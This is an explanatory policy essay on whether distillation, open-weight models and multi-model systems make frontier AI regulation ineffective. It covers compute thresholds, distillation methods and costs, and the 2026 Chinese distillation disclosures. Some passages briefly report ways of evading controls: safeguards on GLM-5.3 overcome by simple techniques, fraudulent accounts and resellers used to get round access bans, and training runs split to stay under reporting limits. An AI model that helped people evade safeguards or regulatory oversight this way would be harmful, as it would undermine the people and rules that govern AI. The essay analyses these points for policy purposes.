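# Do distillation, open models, public datasets and multi-model systems make AI regulation ineffective?

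## What the claim says and how to test it

Frontier models are the AI models at or near the highest general capability at a given time. Since 2023, governments have written rules for the companies that build them. Critics often object that controlling the first developer achieves little, because whatever a frontier model can do soon spreads to other developers and users. They say a developer can train a model on another model's outputs, download a finished model and alter it, draw on public datasets, or combine several models in one product. Others reply that the most capable systems still need scarce chips and very expensive training runs, which governments can see and control.

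### How developers train, copy and release models

A large language model consists mostly of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a computer adjusts until the model produces useful text. Developers do this in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns from a very large general dataset. In post-training, the developer refines the model by having it imitate good answers and by reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behaviour. Post-training alone can improve a model a good deal. When the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it said that it had kept the base model of GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, as noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports.

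Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. A common rule of thumb for language models is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where a token is a word or a piece of a word in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer chooses both quantities before the run begins, so it can forecast the total.

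Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, the teacher. The outputs give the student's developer ready-made examples of good answers, which saves some of the work that went into developing the teacher. They are a form of synthetic data, meaning training data produced by a model rather than a person. Distillation is an ordinary technique, and the controversy is about using it without authorisation, in breach of the teacher's terms of use or access limits. Companies and officials often call this a "distillation attack" or "adversarial distillation", but critics dispute those names. In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the Chinese company Moonshot of building its Kimi K3 model this way from Anthropic's model Fable, according to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026).

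Users reach a closed model only through a service that its developer or a cloud company runs. Anyone can download the parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model and run or modify them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a comparison of the two kinds of model by the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the consequences. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban a customer, fix a safeguard or withdraw the model, but it permanently loses those options once it publishes the weights. Users of an open-weight model can keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model to a task, and rely on it not to change or disappear. Some safety research also requires access to the weights.

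### Why lawmakers chose training compute

Nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do before it exists, so a law that applies during development must rely on some other property. Pre-training scale worked well for this between about 2020 and 2024. Researchers had found "scaling laws", formulas fitted to earlier training runs that relate a model's performance to its size, data and compute. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that scale appealed to regulators because they could see who was preparing a large run by tracking compute and energy, and could roughly predict how capable the resulting model would be.

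Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, adds that few companies can afford the largest runs, so a rule for those runs doesn't affect anyone else. Compute is also physical. Kembery quotes a 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues, the standard case for governing AI through computing power, which describes compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". A large data centre is hard to hide, a supplier can refuse to deliver chips, and an inspector can count them. A handful of companies also dominate the supply chain. Even *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026), which presents its method of training models on networks of consumer machines as an attack on this bottleneck, lists the same properties as the source of compute governance's power.

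President Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, applied this reasoning by setting compute thresholds. It required developers to report to the federal government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the model was trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but some laws now in force still define frontier models by training compute.

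Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, thought the order's threshold was a plausible first draft. In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, he interpreted its basic purpose as getting OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta to talk to the government about their development and safety plans. A crude threshold that covers four known companies is good enough for that. He doubted it would work for anything more lasting, for reasons that are part of the wider case against frontier regulation.

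### The claim in premises

The claim that regulation is futile has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Soon after a frontier model shows a new capability, others can reproduce that capability cheaply.
2. The reproduced capability reaches people or companies whom the rule does not bind.
3. This happens before the rule has done its work.
4. Therefore the rule fails.

All three premises have to hold. A rule for the original developer keeps most of its effect if copies stay expensive or poor, if the law also binds the copiers, or if the rule achieves its purpose early. Rules differ in how much time they need, so facts about technology alone can't settle whether "AI regulation" in general is ineffective.

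The basic premise about cost has considerable support. Kembery cites a projection by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that the cost of training a model to any given level of capability falls about a thousandfold in five years, or roughly fourfold a year. The projection assumes that the trends of the early 2020s continue, and it covers the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability, while the frontier keeps advancing. It also doesn't address how a capability spreads. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, wants policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before they restrict it. If rival developers would have reached the same capability on their own, even a rule that stopped all distillation could change little.

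Kembery describes three ways a model can escape a rule based on a compute threshold. The model may need too little compute to cross the threshold, it may cross the threshold without its developer reporting it properly, or its developer may work in another country while people inside the jurisdiction use the model. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) makes a related complaint that existing safety schemes mostly address what a single developer does with its own technology. Capabilities also spread through published research, open-weight releases and unauthorised distillation, which no single developer controls. ARI concludes that the schemes need improving, so it is possible to accept that capabilities spread in these ways and still support regulation.

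### Versions of the claim

Kembery's version is one of the broadest. His July 2024 Cambridge dissertation names five developments that weaken the link between danger and large, visible training runs: small models, hidden models, augmented models, decentralised processes and open-weight models. Augmented models are ones improved after training by better prompting, added tools or further fine-tuning. He cites an estimate that such techniques can yield gains equal to those from 5 to 20 times more training compute, at less than 1% of the cost. Yet he expects compute to remain important for governing the largest models, and he wants governments to add controls on algorithms, data and decentralised computing. He also warns that progress in small models may hit unknown ceilings. Decentralised networks were tiny at the time. One he discusses offered 85 of Nvidia's A100 chips, when a mid-sized AI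 company might own 5,400.

Ball's objection is narrower and is to the threshold itself. As compute gets cheaper, a fixed threshold gradually covers start-ups and other small developers, and lawmakers have to raise it to spare them. But developers also learn to get more from each operation, so a higher threshold misses small models that can do what large ones did a few years before. His example is GPT-4, which he puts at 1.8 trillion parameters. Within 18 months of its release, models with 8 billion parameters matched it on key benchmarks, though that is weaker than matching it in general use. He adds that OpenAI's o1 models, which do better when they get more time to reason about a question, would probably have fallen outside SB 1047, a California bill with a 10²⁶ threshold that the governor vetoed in 2024. A legislature could accept these objections and still regulate frontier developers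 by some other test, although Ball thinks that regulating models has serious downsides however lawmakers draw the line.

A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American foreign-policy institute, raises similar doubts about any rule that regulates single models. Powerful products now often combine several models with other software, and their risks come partly from that software and from the computing power they use when they run. These multi-model systems route, combine or check the work of several models, often with tools. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) observes that most concrete policy still manages risk by the amount of compute, while low-compute models are gaining abilities that once required a frontier system.

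*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) goes further and questions whether frontier models will keep their advantage. In its strategic model, each further increase in training compute brings a smaller gain, so the lead of very large models over cheap ones shrinks over time. Limiting total compute might then not stop frontier capability from becoming available nearly everywhere. This result depends on diminishing returns, and the paper cautions that new methods could change how developers build AI.

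In *6 months to live for open models*, Nathan Lambert (2026), an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, separates two questions that American politics had conflated by the summer of 2026: what to do about distillation, and what to do about open models with frontier capabilities. He argues that an American ban on such models would not stop a malicious user from running them unless China banned them too. He thinks only a global agreement could cap the capabilities of open models. His argument is about jurisdiction, so it would hold even if every open model came from expensive, independent work without distillation.

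The cybersecurity newsletter Risky Business had already applied the argument to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Its June 2026 article, *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interpreted a warning from the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance as an admission that nobody could limit AI's offensive cyber abilities to benign users any longer. Some people who share that view still think restrictions are useful, because a few months' delay helps if defenders use the time to fix their systems.

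### The opposing claim

The case for regulating through compute and cost rests on three premises: new general capabilities appear first in the most expensive training runs; only a few companies can assemble the chips, power and money for such a run; and governments can detect, count and withhold those inputs. If these hold, governments can set conditions on the developers who reach a new capability first, even if older capabilities spread freely. Cheaper training does not obviously weaken this case, because it has two effects. The access effect lets more actors reach a given level of capability, and the performance effect lets the richest actors use the same savings to reach a higher one. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) finds both effects in one technology, training spread across several sites. Such training will probably help leading companies get round limits on electricity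 and reinforce their dominance, while decentralised training, together with distillation and better algorithms, could become a major driver of proliferation.

So the two sides can agree on most of the facts and still disagree about which capabilities matter. If a fixed level of capability is enough to do serious harm, the access effect will eventually make it available to many people, and the leaders being further ahead does little to reduce that danger. Control over a few very large training runs remains valuable if the worst risks come from the newest capabilities.

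### Five aims of regulation

Whether a rule is "ineffective" also depends on what it was for. Rules for frontier AI have at least five distinct aims.

Some rules aim to make frontier development visible to officials. A duty to report large training runs succeeds when officials learn of a run, even if someone makes a cheap copy of the model a year later. It would fail if a frontier run took place without officials knowing. Ball, in Hyperdimensional, imagines a developer splitting one run among several data centres so that each share stays below a reporting limit, though he is unsure this will ever be feasible.

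Other rules require or encourage tests before release. A presidential order created a voluntary evaluation framework in June 2026, which the Hoover Institution, an American policy institute, regards as a remnant of precaution. Officials can learn little from a test of the original model about the safeguards of a distilled or modified descendant, which may reach the public untested. But they can still learn which abilities to expect in other models before long.

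Export controls and limits on who may buy access are meant to deny a capability to certain actors. The spread of capabilities weakens these rules the most, because restricting one company's model no longer keeps a capability from an excluded actor who can download a model with an equivalent one.

Another aim is to keep safeguards attached to a model. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, notes in its assessment of GLM-5.2 that people who host an open-weight model themselves can bypass its safeguards, even if those safeguards resist hostile prompts well. A developer can instead weaken a capability before publishing the weights. Moonshot says it removed cyber-related data from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The company reports that the model then scored 81.0% on its own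 cyber benchmark, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without such measures. Nobody has independently verified those figures, and the weakened model still outperformed its predecessor.

Finally, a rule may give defenders more time. AISI treats the open-weight lag, the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed one, as a period in which defenders with access to the best closed systems can prepare. It measured this lag at four to seven months for cyber capabilities in mid-2026. A rule with this aim can succeed even if the capability eventually spreads.

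The history of Claude Mythos Preview shows how the spread of a capability can defeat some of these aims but not another. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 as the first that could build sophisticated software exploits from start to finish on its own, and offered it only to selected defenders. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic publication, that the defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. In August, Z.ai released GLM-5.3. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that Anthropic's testers got working exploits from GLM-5.3 in 50 of 410 attempts on a benchmark of flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview. Simple techniques overcame GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100%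 of Anthropic's simulated tests.

Denial had therefore lasted about four months, and the safeguards on Mythos Preview did not limit people who used GLM-5.3. Defenders still got a real head start, because they had already found thousands of flaws. The restriction was Anthropic's own decision rather than a law, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the comparison because it sells closed models. The value of the head start is also hard to judge. In early October, Lambert wrote that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had come out as an open-weight model in April. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which some people called "Black October". At the end of the month, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* but admitted he was nervous about it.

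### Questions to ask of any rule

An assessment of a proposed rule can begin with its aim and then ask six questions.

- **What spreads?** It may be a model's general ability, a single skill such as writing exploits, or a method that other developers still have to carry out for themselves.
- **How soon?** The delay means little until someone compares it with the time that the rule needs, whether that is a few weeks for a test or years for the repair of old software.
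- **At what cost?** The bill includes data, computing power and skilled staff, and also the expense of running the model afterwards.
- **To whom?** A capability that reaches three well-funded companies presents a different problem from one that any criminal can download.
- **Does the rule's wording reach it?** A definition may cover the original model and miss a distilled student, a modified copy or a product that combines several models.
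- **Who can enforce it?** Some authority has to be able to find the developer, host, cloud company or user on whom the duty falls, and to impose a penalty that matters to them.

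## How much distillation transfers

People who argue that regulation is futile assume that others can cheaply reproduce a new capability. Distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher model's answers, seems the easiest way to do so, because frontier companies sell their models' answers to millions of customers. The student does pick up some of the teacher's abilities, but its developer must still start from a capable model, and people disagree about how much the answers add.

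### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Distillation began as a way of shrinking models. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, wanted to compress large models for recognising images and speech into smaller ones that were cheap enough to run for many users. A model of this kind gives each possible answer a raw score, called a logit. It then turns the scores into probabilities with a formula called the softmax:

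q_i(T) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit for answer i, and T is the "temperature", which is normally 1. A higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly. Suppose three answers have logits of 5, 2 and 0. At a temperature of 1 their probabilities are 94.6%, 4.7% and 0.6%, and at a temperature of 5 they are 52%, 29% and 19%. The higher temperature makes the teacher's ranking of the wrong answers more visible, and a label that gives only the correct answer omits that ranking. In the paper's example, a model is very unlikely to mistake a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still far more likely than mistaking it for a carrot.

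The student then trains on two goals at once:

L = λT² × [−Σ_i p_i(T) log q_i(T)] + (1 − λ) × [−log q_c(1)]

The first bracket measures how far the student's probabilities, q, are from the teacher's, p, when both use the same high temperature. The second measures how much probability the student gives to the correct answer, c, at the normal temperature. The weight λ sets the balance between them, and Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results by giving the second bracket much less weight. Raising the temperature reduces the first bracket's effect on the parameters by a factor of roughly T², so the formula multiplies that bracket by T² to compensate.

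"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" (2015) compared networks on a standard set of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors, and a smaller one trained in the usual way made 146. The smaller network made only 74 when it also learned to match the large one's probabilities. In another run, the smaller network's training examples included no 3s. After one parameter was adjusted, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, because the large network's probabilities for images of other digits contained information about what a 3 looks like.

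A language model also produces probabilities, one for every token in its vocabulary at each step, so a developer can apply the same loss to it. But the method needs the teacher's full probabilities, and a closed model's customers mostly get text. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert therefore says that nobody can do distillation in this technical sense through a commercial API, the interface a customer's software uses to send requests to a model. A developer can do it with its own models or with an open-weight teacher it runs itself.

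### Training on the teacher's text

A customer who receives only text can train on that. The developer collects prompts, sends them to the teacher, discards bad answers and trains the student to predict the remaining text one token at a time. For an answer made up of tokens x_1, x_2 and so on, the loss is

L = −Σ_t log q(x_t | prompt, x_1 … x_(t−1))

This is the ordinary loss for training a language model, but on text written by the teacher model instead of a person. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an article by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, points out that "distillation" is an inaccurate name for this, though it is what most people now mean by the word.

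*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released that January, describes how to build such a dataset. DeepSeek had a partly trained version of R1 answer each problem several times and kept only the correct answers. It also removed answers that mixed languages or were hard to read. That left about 600,000 reasoning examples, to which DeepSeek added about 200,000 on writing, factual questions and other subjects. It used the full set to train both R1 and several smaller models.

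The reasoning is the most useful part of such an example. A final answer of "12" gives a student model little to imitate, but several thousand tokens of working show it how to set up the problem, notice a mistake and check the result. This is partly why American companies now hide much of their models' reasoning. In a later note, *How distillation is used today*, Lambert says that answers without the reasoning would be very hard to train on.

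A developer can also use a strong model without copying its answers. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes two such uses. The strong model can clean a training set by picking out duplicates, errors and poor text, or it can grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. A simple program can check a sum, but it takes a capable model to judge whether a large program still works fully after a student has translated it into another programming language.

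| Method | What the developer needs from the teacher | Can an API customer do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Matching probabilities | The probability of every possible token | No, but anyone running an open-weight teacher can |
| Training on answers | Text | Yes |
| Training on reasoning | The full written reasoning | Only where the provider reveals it |
| Cleaning data | Judgements in text | Yes |
| Grading answers | Scores or judgements in text | Yes, but it is expensive on a large scale |

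The table covers what is technically possible, but OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict customers from using outputs to develop competing models. Developers with full access to a teacher can also use "on-policy" distillation, in which the student writes its own answer and the teacher's probabilities show, token by token, where the student went wrong. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) lists this among the methods behind that year's frontier models.

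### The computing a student needs

The rule of thumb of 6 × parameters × tokens shows how little computing the distillation step itself takes. DeepSeek's dataset has 804,745 examples with an average of 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion tokens in all. For a student with 32 billion parameters, one pass through the data takes about

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (4.3 × 10⁹) ≈ 8.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP

CNAS, citing Epoch AI, puts the same dataset at 6.4 billion tokens, which would raise the total to 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. But Epoch AI's article gives about 4 billion, which matches DeepSeek's own table. Training on the data two or three times would double or triple the total.

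None of this makes much difference beside the cost of the model that the student starts from. DeepSeek used Qwen2.5-32B, a base model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which reported pre-training the Qwen2.5 family on about 18 trillion tokens:

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (18 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The base model took about 4,200 times as much computing as one pass of distillation. The teacher, R1, also took a lot of computing. It is built on DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its pre-training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

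DeepSeek didn't have to pay to pre-train the student's base model, because Alibaba had published the weights. Other developers can save money the same way as long as someone keeps releasing good base models. If nobody does, a developer who wants a student close to the frontier must pay for its own pre-training.

Reinforcement learning also requires computing that a teacher model can't fully replace. The student has to learn from its own attempts rather than another model's, and Lambert says in Interconnects that generating those attempts takes most of the computing in this stage. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a practitioner at the AI company Zyphra, which also distils, likewise says that distilled data mostly gives the student a starting point. The large gains come afterwards, from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

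### What the experiments found

The best-known sceptical result is now more than three years old. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of text, much of it ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which were which, and rated roughly 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

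The results were different on tests with definite answers. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter base model scored 20 and ChatGPT scored 31. Training on the broad collection of conversations lowered the base model's score to 15. The imitator had learned ChatGPT's style, including its lists and confident tone, but not its knowledge. Using a larger base model improved scores far more than adding conversations did.

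Copying one skill was practical even in 2023, although copying the whole model was not. In the same study, Gudibande and colleagues trained the same base model on only about 6,000 examples, which ChatGPT had generated in the style of the Natural Questions benchmark. The model's score on that benchmark rose from 20 to 27, closing nearly two-thirds of the gap with ChatGPT.

Developers have since had much better material. DeepSeek's dataset was almost 30 times as large as the biggest one in the 2023 study and contained full reasoning that the company had checked for correct answers. The scores that Epoch AI collected for its students show how much a small model can retain:

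| Model | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (mathematics problems) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-parameter base, Qwen2.5-32B, without a teacher, using more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and science problems. The resulting model scored 47.0% on AIME and 55.0% on GPQA Diamond, while the distilled student scored 72.6% and 62.1%. Because both started from the same base, the difference comes from the training. It was cheaper for DeepSeek to do the reinforcement learning once on a large model and distill the results into a small one than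 to repeat it on the small one. But the company concluded that advancing the frontier would still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

These scores probably overstate how well distillation works in general. By the counts in *DeepSeek-R1*, mathematics and code make up about 92% of the tokens in the dataset, so the student models were trained heavily on the kind of material these tests cover. A smaller complication is that Epoch AI says the models learned from R1's token probabilities, while DeepSeek describes a set of written examples. If DeepSeek's description is complete, the results apply directly to what a customer can do with a model's text output.

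Epoch AI used the students to estimate how much pre-training a developer could save. Without distillation, matching a student's score would take several times as much pre-training compute on GPQA Diamond and at least hundreds of times as much on MATH. Because these results differed so widely, Epoch AI looked for broader evidence. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Its training combined distillation with other methods, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than their teachers, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time.

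From this, Epoch AI makes what it calls a weak guess that distillation can reduce the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold, but it doubts that the saving reaches tenfold. Tenfold is roughly the gap that matters commercially, because Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

Comparing two training runs of the same model, one with a rival's outputs and one without, would measure the effect of distillation more cleanly. In June 2026 CNAS was still calling for controlled experiments on distillation. It noted that outsiders lack the Chinese base models and the data, and that repeating a frontier run would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Smaller experiments are affordable, but their results may not hold for frontier models.

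### The 2026 disclosures

In February 2026 the three leading American developers published evidence of unauthorised distillation. The most detailed account, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models, through about 24,000 accounts, to three Chinese companies. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, mainly on coding and tool use. Moonshot accounted for over 3.4 million, on similar subjects and computer vision, and DeepSeek for about 150,000, some of which used Claude to grade answers. Anthropic says the companies used fraudulent accounts and resellers to get round its ban on Chinese customers.

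OpenAI told a committee of the House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' outputs, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its model's reasoning but didn't say who was behind it. The American companies hold the records behind these claims and compete with the developers they accuse, which is a reason for caution about the details. But there is little doubt that companies distill competitors' models, and not only in China. When a lawyer asked Elon Musk in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, he answered "Partly," according to Interconnects' *The distillation panic*.

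Anthropic's post gives the number of exchanges but not their length. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. If the exchanges were instead as long as the examples in DeepSeek's dataset, the total would be about 88 billion. Coding agents also reread the same files many times during a task, so the amount of distinct text could be smaller than the number of tokens processed.

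Even the high estimate is affordable. In early 2026 Anthropic's list prices were $15 per million output tokens for its mid-range Sonnet models and $25 for Opus 4.6, its top model. At those rates, 150 billion tokens would cost $2.3 million to $3.8 million, and 400 billion would cost $6 million to $10 million. Prompts would add to the bill, and resellers may charge different rates. A dataset the size of DeepSeek's would cost about $65,000 to $110,000, or a few times that if the developer threw many answers away. Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) puts the cost of training a leading model at tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

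The purchase also brings computing power, because the teacher's answers are generated on the American company's chips. In Interconnects, Lambert calls distillation a shortcut to more compute for anyone who has money but can't get enough hardware. He thinks getting access to a forbidden API is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips. Anthropic maintains that distillation strengthens the case for export controls, because a company needs advanced chips to use the extracted data at scale. Both points can be right, because distillation weakens a chip restriction without making it pointless. The student still needs chips for its own base model and reinforcement learning.

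Based on the February figures, Lambert thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect on its next model, but the data that Moonshot and MiniMax gathered could have meaningfully improved their post-training. Olmo 3, which he helped to build, used 20 billion tokens of this kind of data, and he says ten times as much would be very reasonable. He adds that the data is hard to use. Researchers have often found that answers from a given teacher unexpectedly make a student worse, and in his later note he says the best teacher is often a smaller, surprising model rather than the strongest one.

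### How much of China's progress comes from distillation

In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times in November 2026, a US official said Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and both sides have an interest in how much credit distillation gets.

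The reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings, job advertisements and government documents. In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a second OpenAI model and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples. In another, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. In a third, from February 2026, GPT-4o wrote plans for coordinating several AI agents on programming problems. The review shows that distillation has spread from universities into ordinary industrial use, but not how good the same models would have been without it. Projects of 10,000 examples are also far too small to account for a frontier model's capabilities.

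CNAS makes the strongest case for a large effect, and much of that case rests on how the companies behave. It argues that MiniMax and the others, which are capable companies in a fiercely competitive market, would hardly put so much effort into distillation campaigns if the campaigns didn't help them. When Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting data, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. CNAS also cites a researcher at Fudan University who said that Chinese companies must end their reliance on shortcuts, and notes that China has a less developed industry for buying training data from human experts.

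This shows that distillation is worth more to these companies than it costs, but it costs only a few million dollars. A developer would pay that for even a modest improvement, so the spending doesn't show how large the improvement was. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* offers another possible explanation for the shortage of expert data. It suggests that Chinese companies prefer models to human experts because models are far cheaper and less trouble, and that China has plenty of experts who could write the data if necessary. If so, an effective ban would raise costs for a while and then matter much less. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* adds that independent companies need the data most. Developers inside large technology groups can use data from their sister businesses, so a ban would affect them less.

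CNAS explains why benchmark scores can't be used to measure the effect of distillation. Chinese models come closer to American ones on science and coding tests than on abstract puzzles. Distillation would produce that pattern if science and coding skills are easier to extract, but so would a decision to spend limited resources on skills that customers pay for.

A model that misidentifies itself as another company's may have been trained on that company's outputs, but the mistake doesn't prove deliberate distillation. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* describes a study in which Alibaba's Qwen-Max identified itself as Claude and DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI as its creator. The researchers ranked both among the models they most suspected of being distilled. Lambert also attributes such mistakes to training on another model's text. But in *DeepSeek-R1*,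 DeepSeek says that it pre-trained V3's base only on ordinary web pages and e-books, some of which contained many answers from OpenAI's models, and that it didn't add such answers deliberately. This is the company's own account, and it covers only pre-training.

It isn't always clear what should count as distillation. Interconnects gives the example of a team that uses a GPT model to make training data for a small program that converts PDFs to text. The team then uses the program to produce a huge dataset and trains a new model from scratch on it. Whether the final model is "distilled from GPT" depends on the definition, and so will an official's estimate of distillation's share.

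Most of the independent assessments fall between the two positions in the Reuters article. Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told senators that distillation clearly helps Chinese developers but is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up. She considers several other factors at least as important, including real innovation, staff who carry ideas between companies, and theft by other means. In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, Wildeford and Bearman argue for sanctions against the companies involved, but they call the size of the transfer "unclear and disputed".

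Lambert goes further in *How distillation is used today* and argues that distillation is becoming less important. He thinks it helps most when a developer enters a field where American models are far ahead, such as advanced physics, and needs a first set of good answers. A long process of filtering and reinforcement learning follows, which he says accounts for more of the final result than it did a few years ago. He also thinks Fable appeared too late to have had any influence as a teacher on Kimi K3, the model at the centre of the White House accusation in July 2026. He argues from timing and experience of building models, and has not seen Moonshot's training records. Still, no claim that distillation explains most of China's progress, including the official's "main reason", has comparable technical evidence behind it.

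### Whether a student can pass its teacher

If distilled models always performed worse than their teachers, a frontier developer would keep some lead however much others copied. A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that distilled models don't reproduce the original's full performance. Gudibande and colleagues likewise expected the teacher's abilities to roughly limit what imitation could achieve.

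Filtering the teacher's answers weakens the limit that its ability places on the student. If a teacher solves a certain kind of problem 60% of the time and its attempts are independent, four attempts will include at least one correct solution about 97% of the time (1 − 0.4⁴ ≈ 0.97). A developer who keeps only the correct solutions gets training data that is better than the teacher's typical answer. This works only where someone can check the answers, as in mathematics or code. The developer can also combine several teachers and then continue with reinforcement learning, which doesn't depend on any of them.

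Lambert believes something similar has happened inside Anthropic, where a mid-sized Sonnet model at one point outperformed the larger Opus. He attributes much of Sonnet's success to distillation from Opus. He thinks a Chinese model is unlikely to pass the American frontier this way, but he doesn't rule it out. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, thinks the White House's description was already no longer consistently true, and cites the cybersecurity skills of Z.ai's GLM-5.1. That example doesn't show how much of the model's skill came from distillation and how much from Z.ai's own training.

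The writer Kevin Xu, as relayed by Interconnects, argues that companies dependent on distillation never learn the techniques they would need to take the lead. If he is right, cutting them off from distillation would slow them down at first but make them stronger competitors later.

### Whether safeguards transfer

Anthropic warns that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so dangerous capabilities could spread without them. Just Security says academic and industry research suggests the same. In the 2023 experiment, however, Gudibande and colleagues' models produced less toxic text as they were trained on more of ChatGPT's conversations, because the models had also learned to decline certain requests, as ChatGPT does.

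What a student learns depends on what its developer collects. ChatGPT's public conversations included refusals, so students trained on them learned to refuse. A developer that asks a teacher only about coding will receive few refusals and can delete those. Distillation can't transfer monitoring or customer bans, because they happen on the original developer's servers. A student that has learned to avoid toxic language may still help a determined user who wants to build a weapon.

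The student model's developer can add its own safeguards. DeepSeek trained one of R1's reward models on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe, and rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, comparable to GPT-4o's. The student's safety therefore depends on what its developer chooses to do and on whether any law binds that developer.

### Whether a match on benchmarks is a match in use

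The crowd workers in 2023 mistook a confident style for knowledge. Benchmarks can also mislead, because a developer can distil just the skills they measure. Epoch AI warns that distilled models may do well on a chosen set of tests and worse elsewhere, and notes that OpenAI's mini models often do worse on tasks that require recalling many facts. In Interconnects, Lambert says that Chinese companies' approach to benchmarks makes them look somewhat closer to the frontier than they are.

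R1 shows how uneven the results can be. It did very well in mathematics competitions such as AIME, but DeepSeek admitted that it couldn't use tools like search engines and was little better than V3 at software engineering. A buyer who wanted a general assistant in January 2025 would have learned little about those weaknesses from R1's AIME score.

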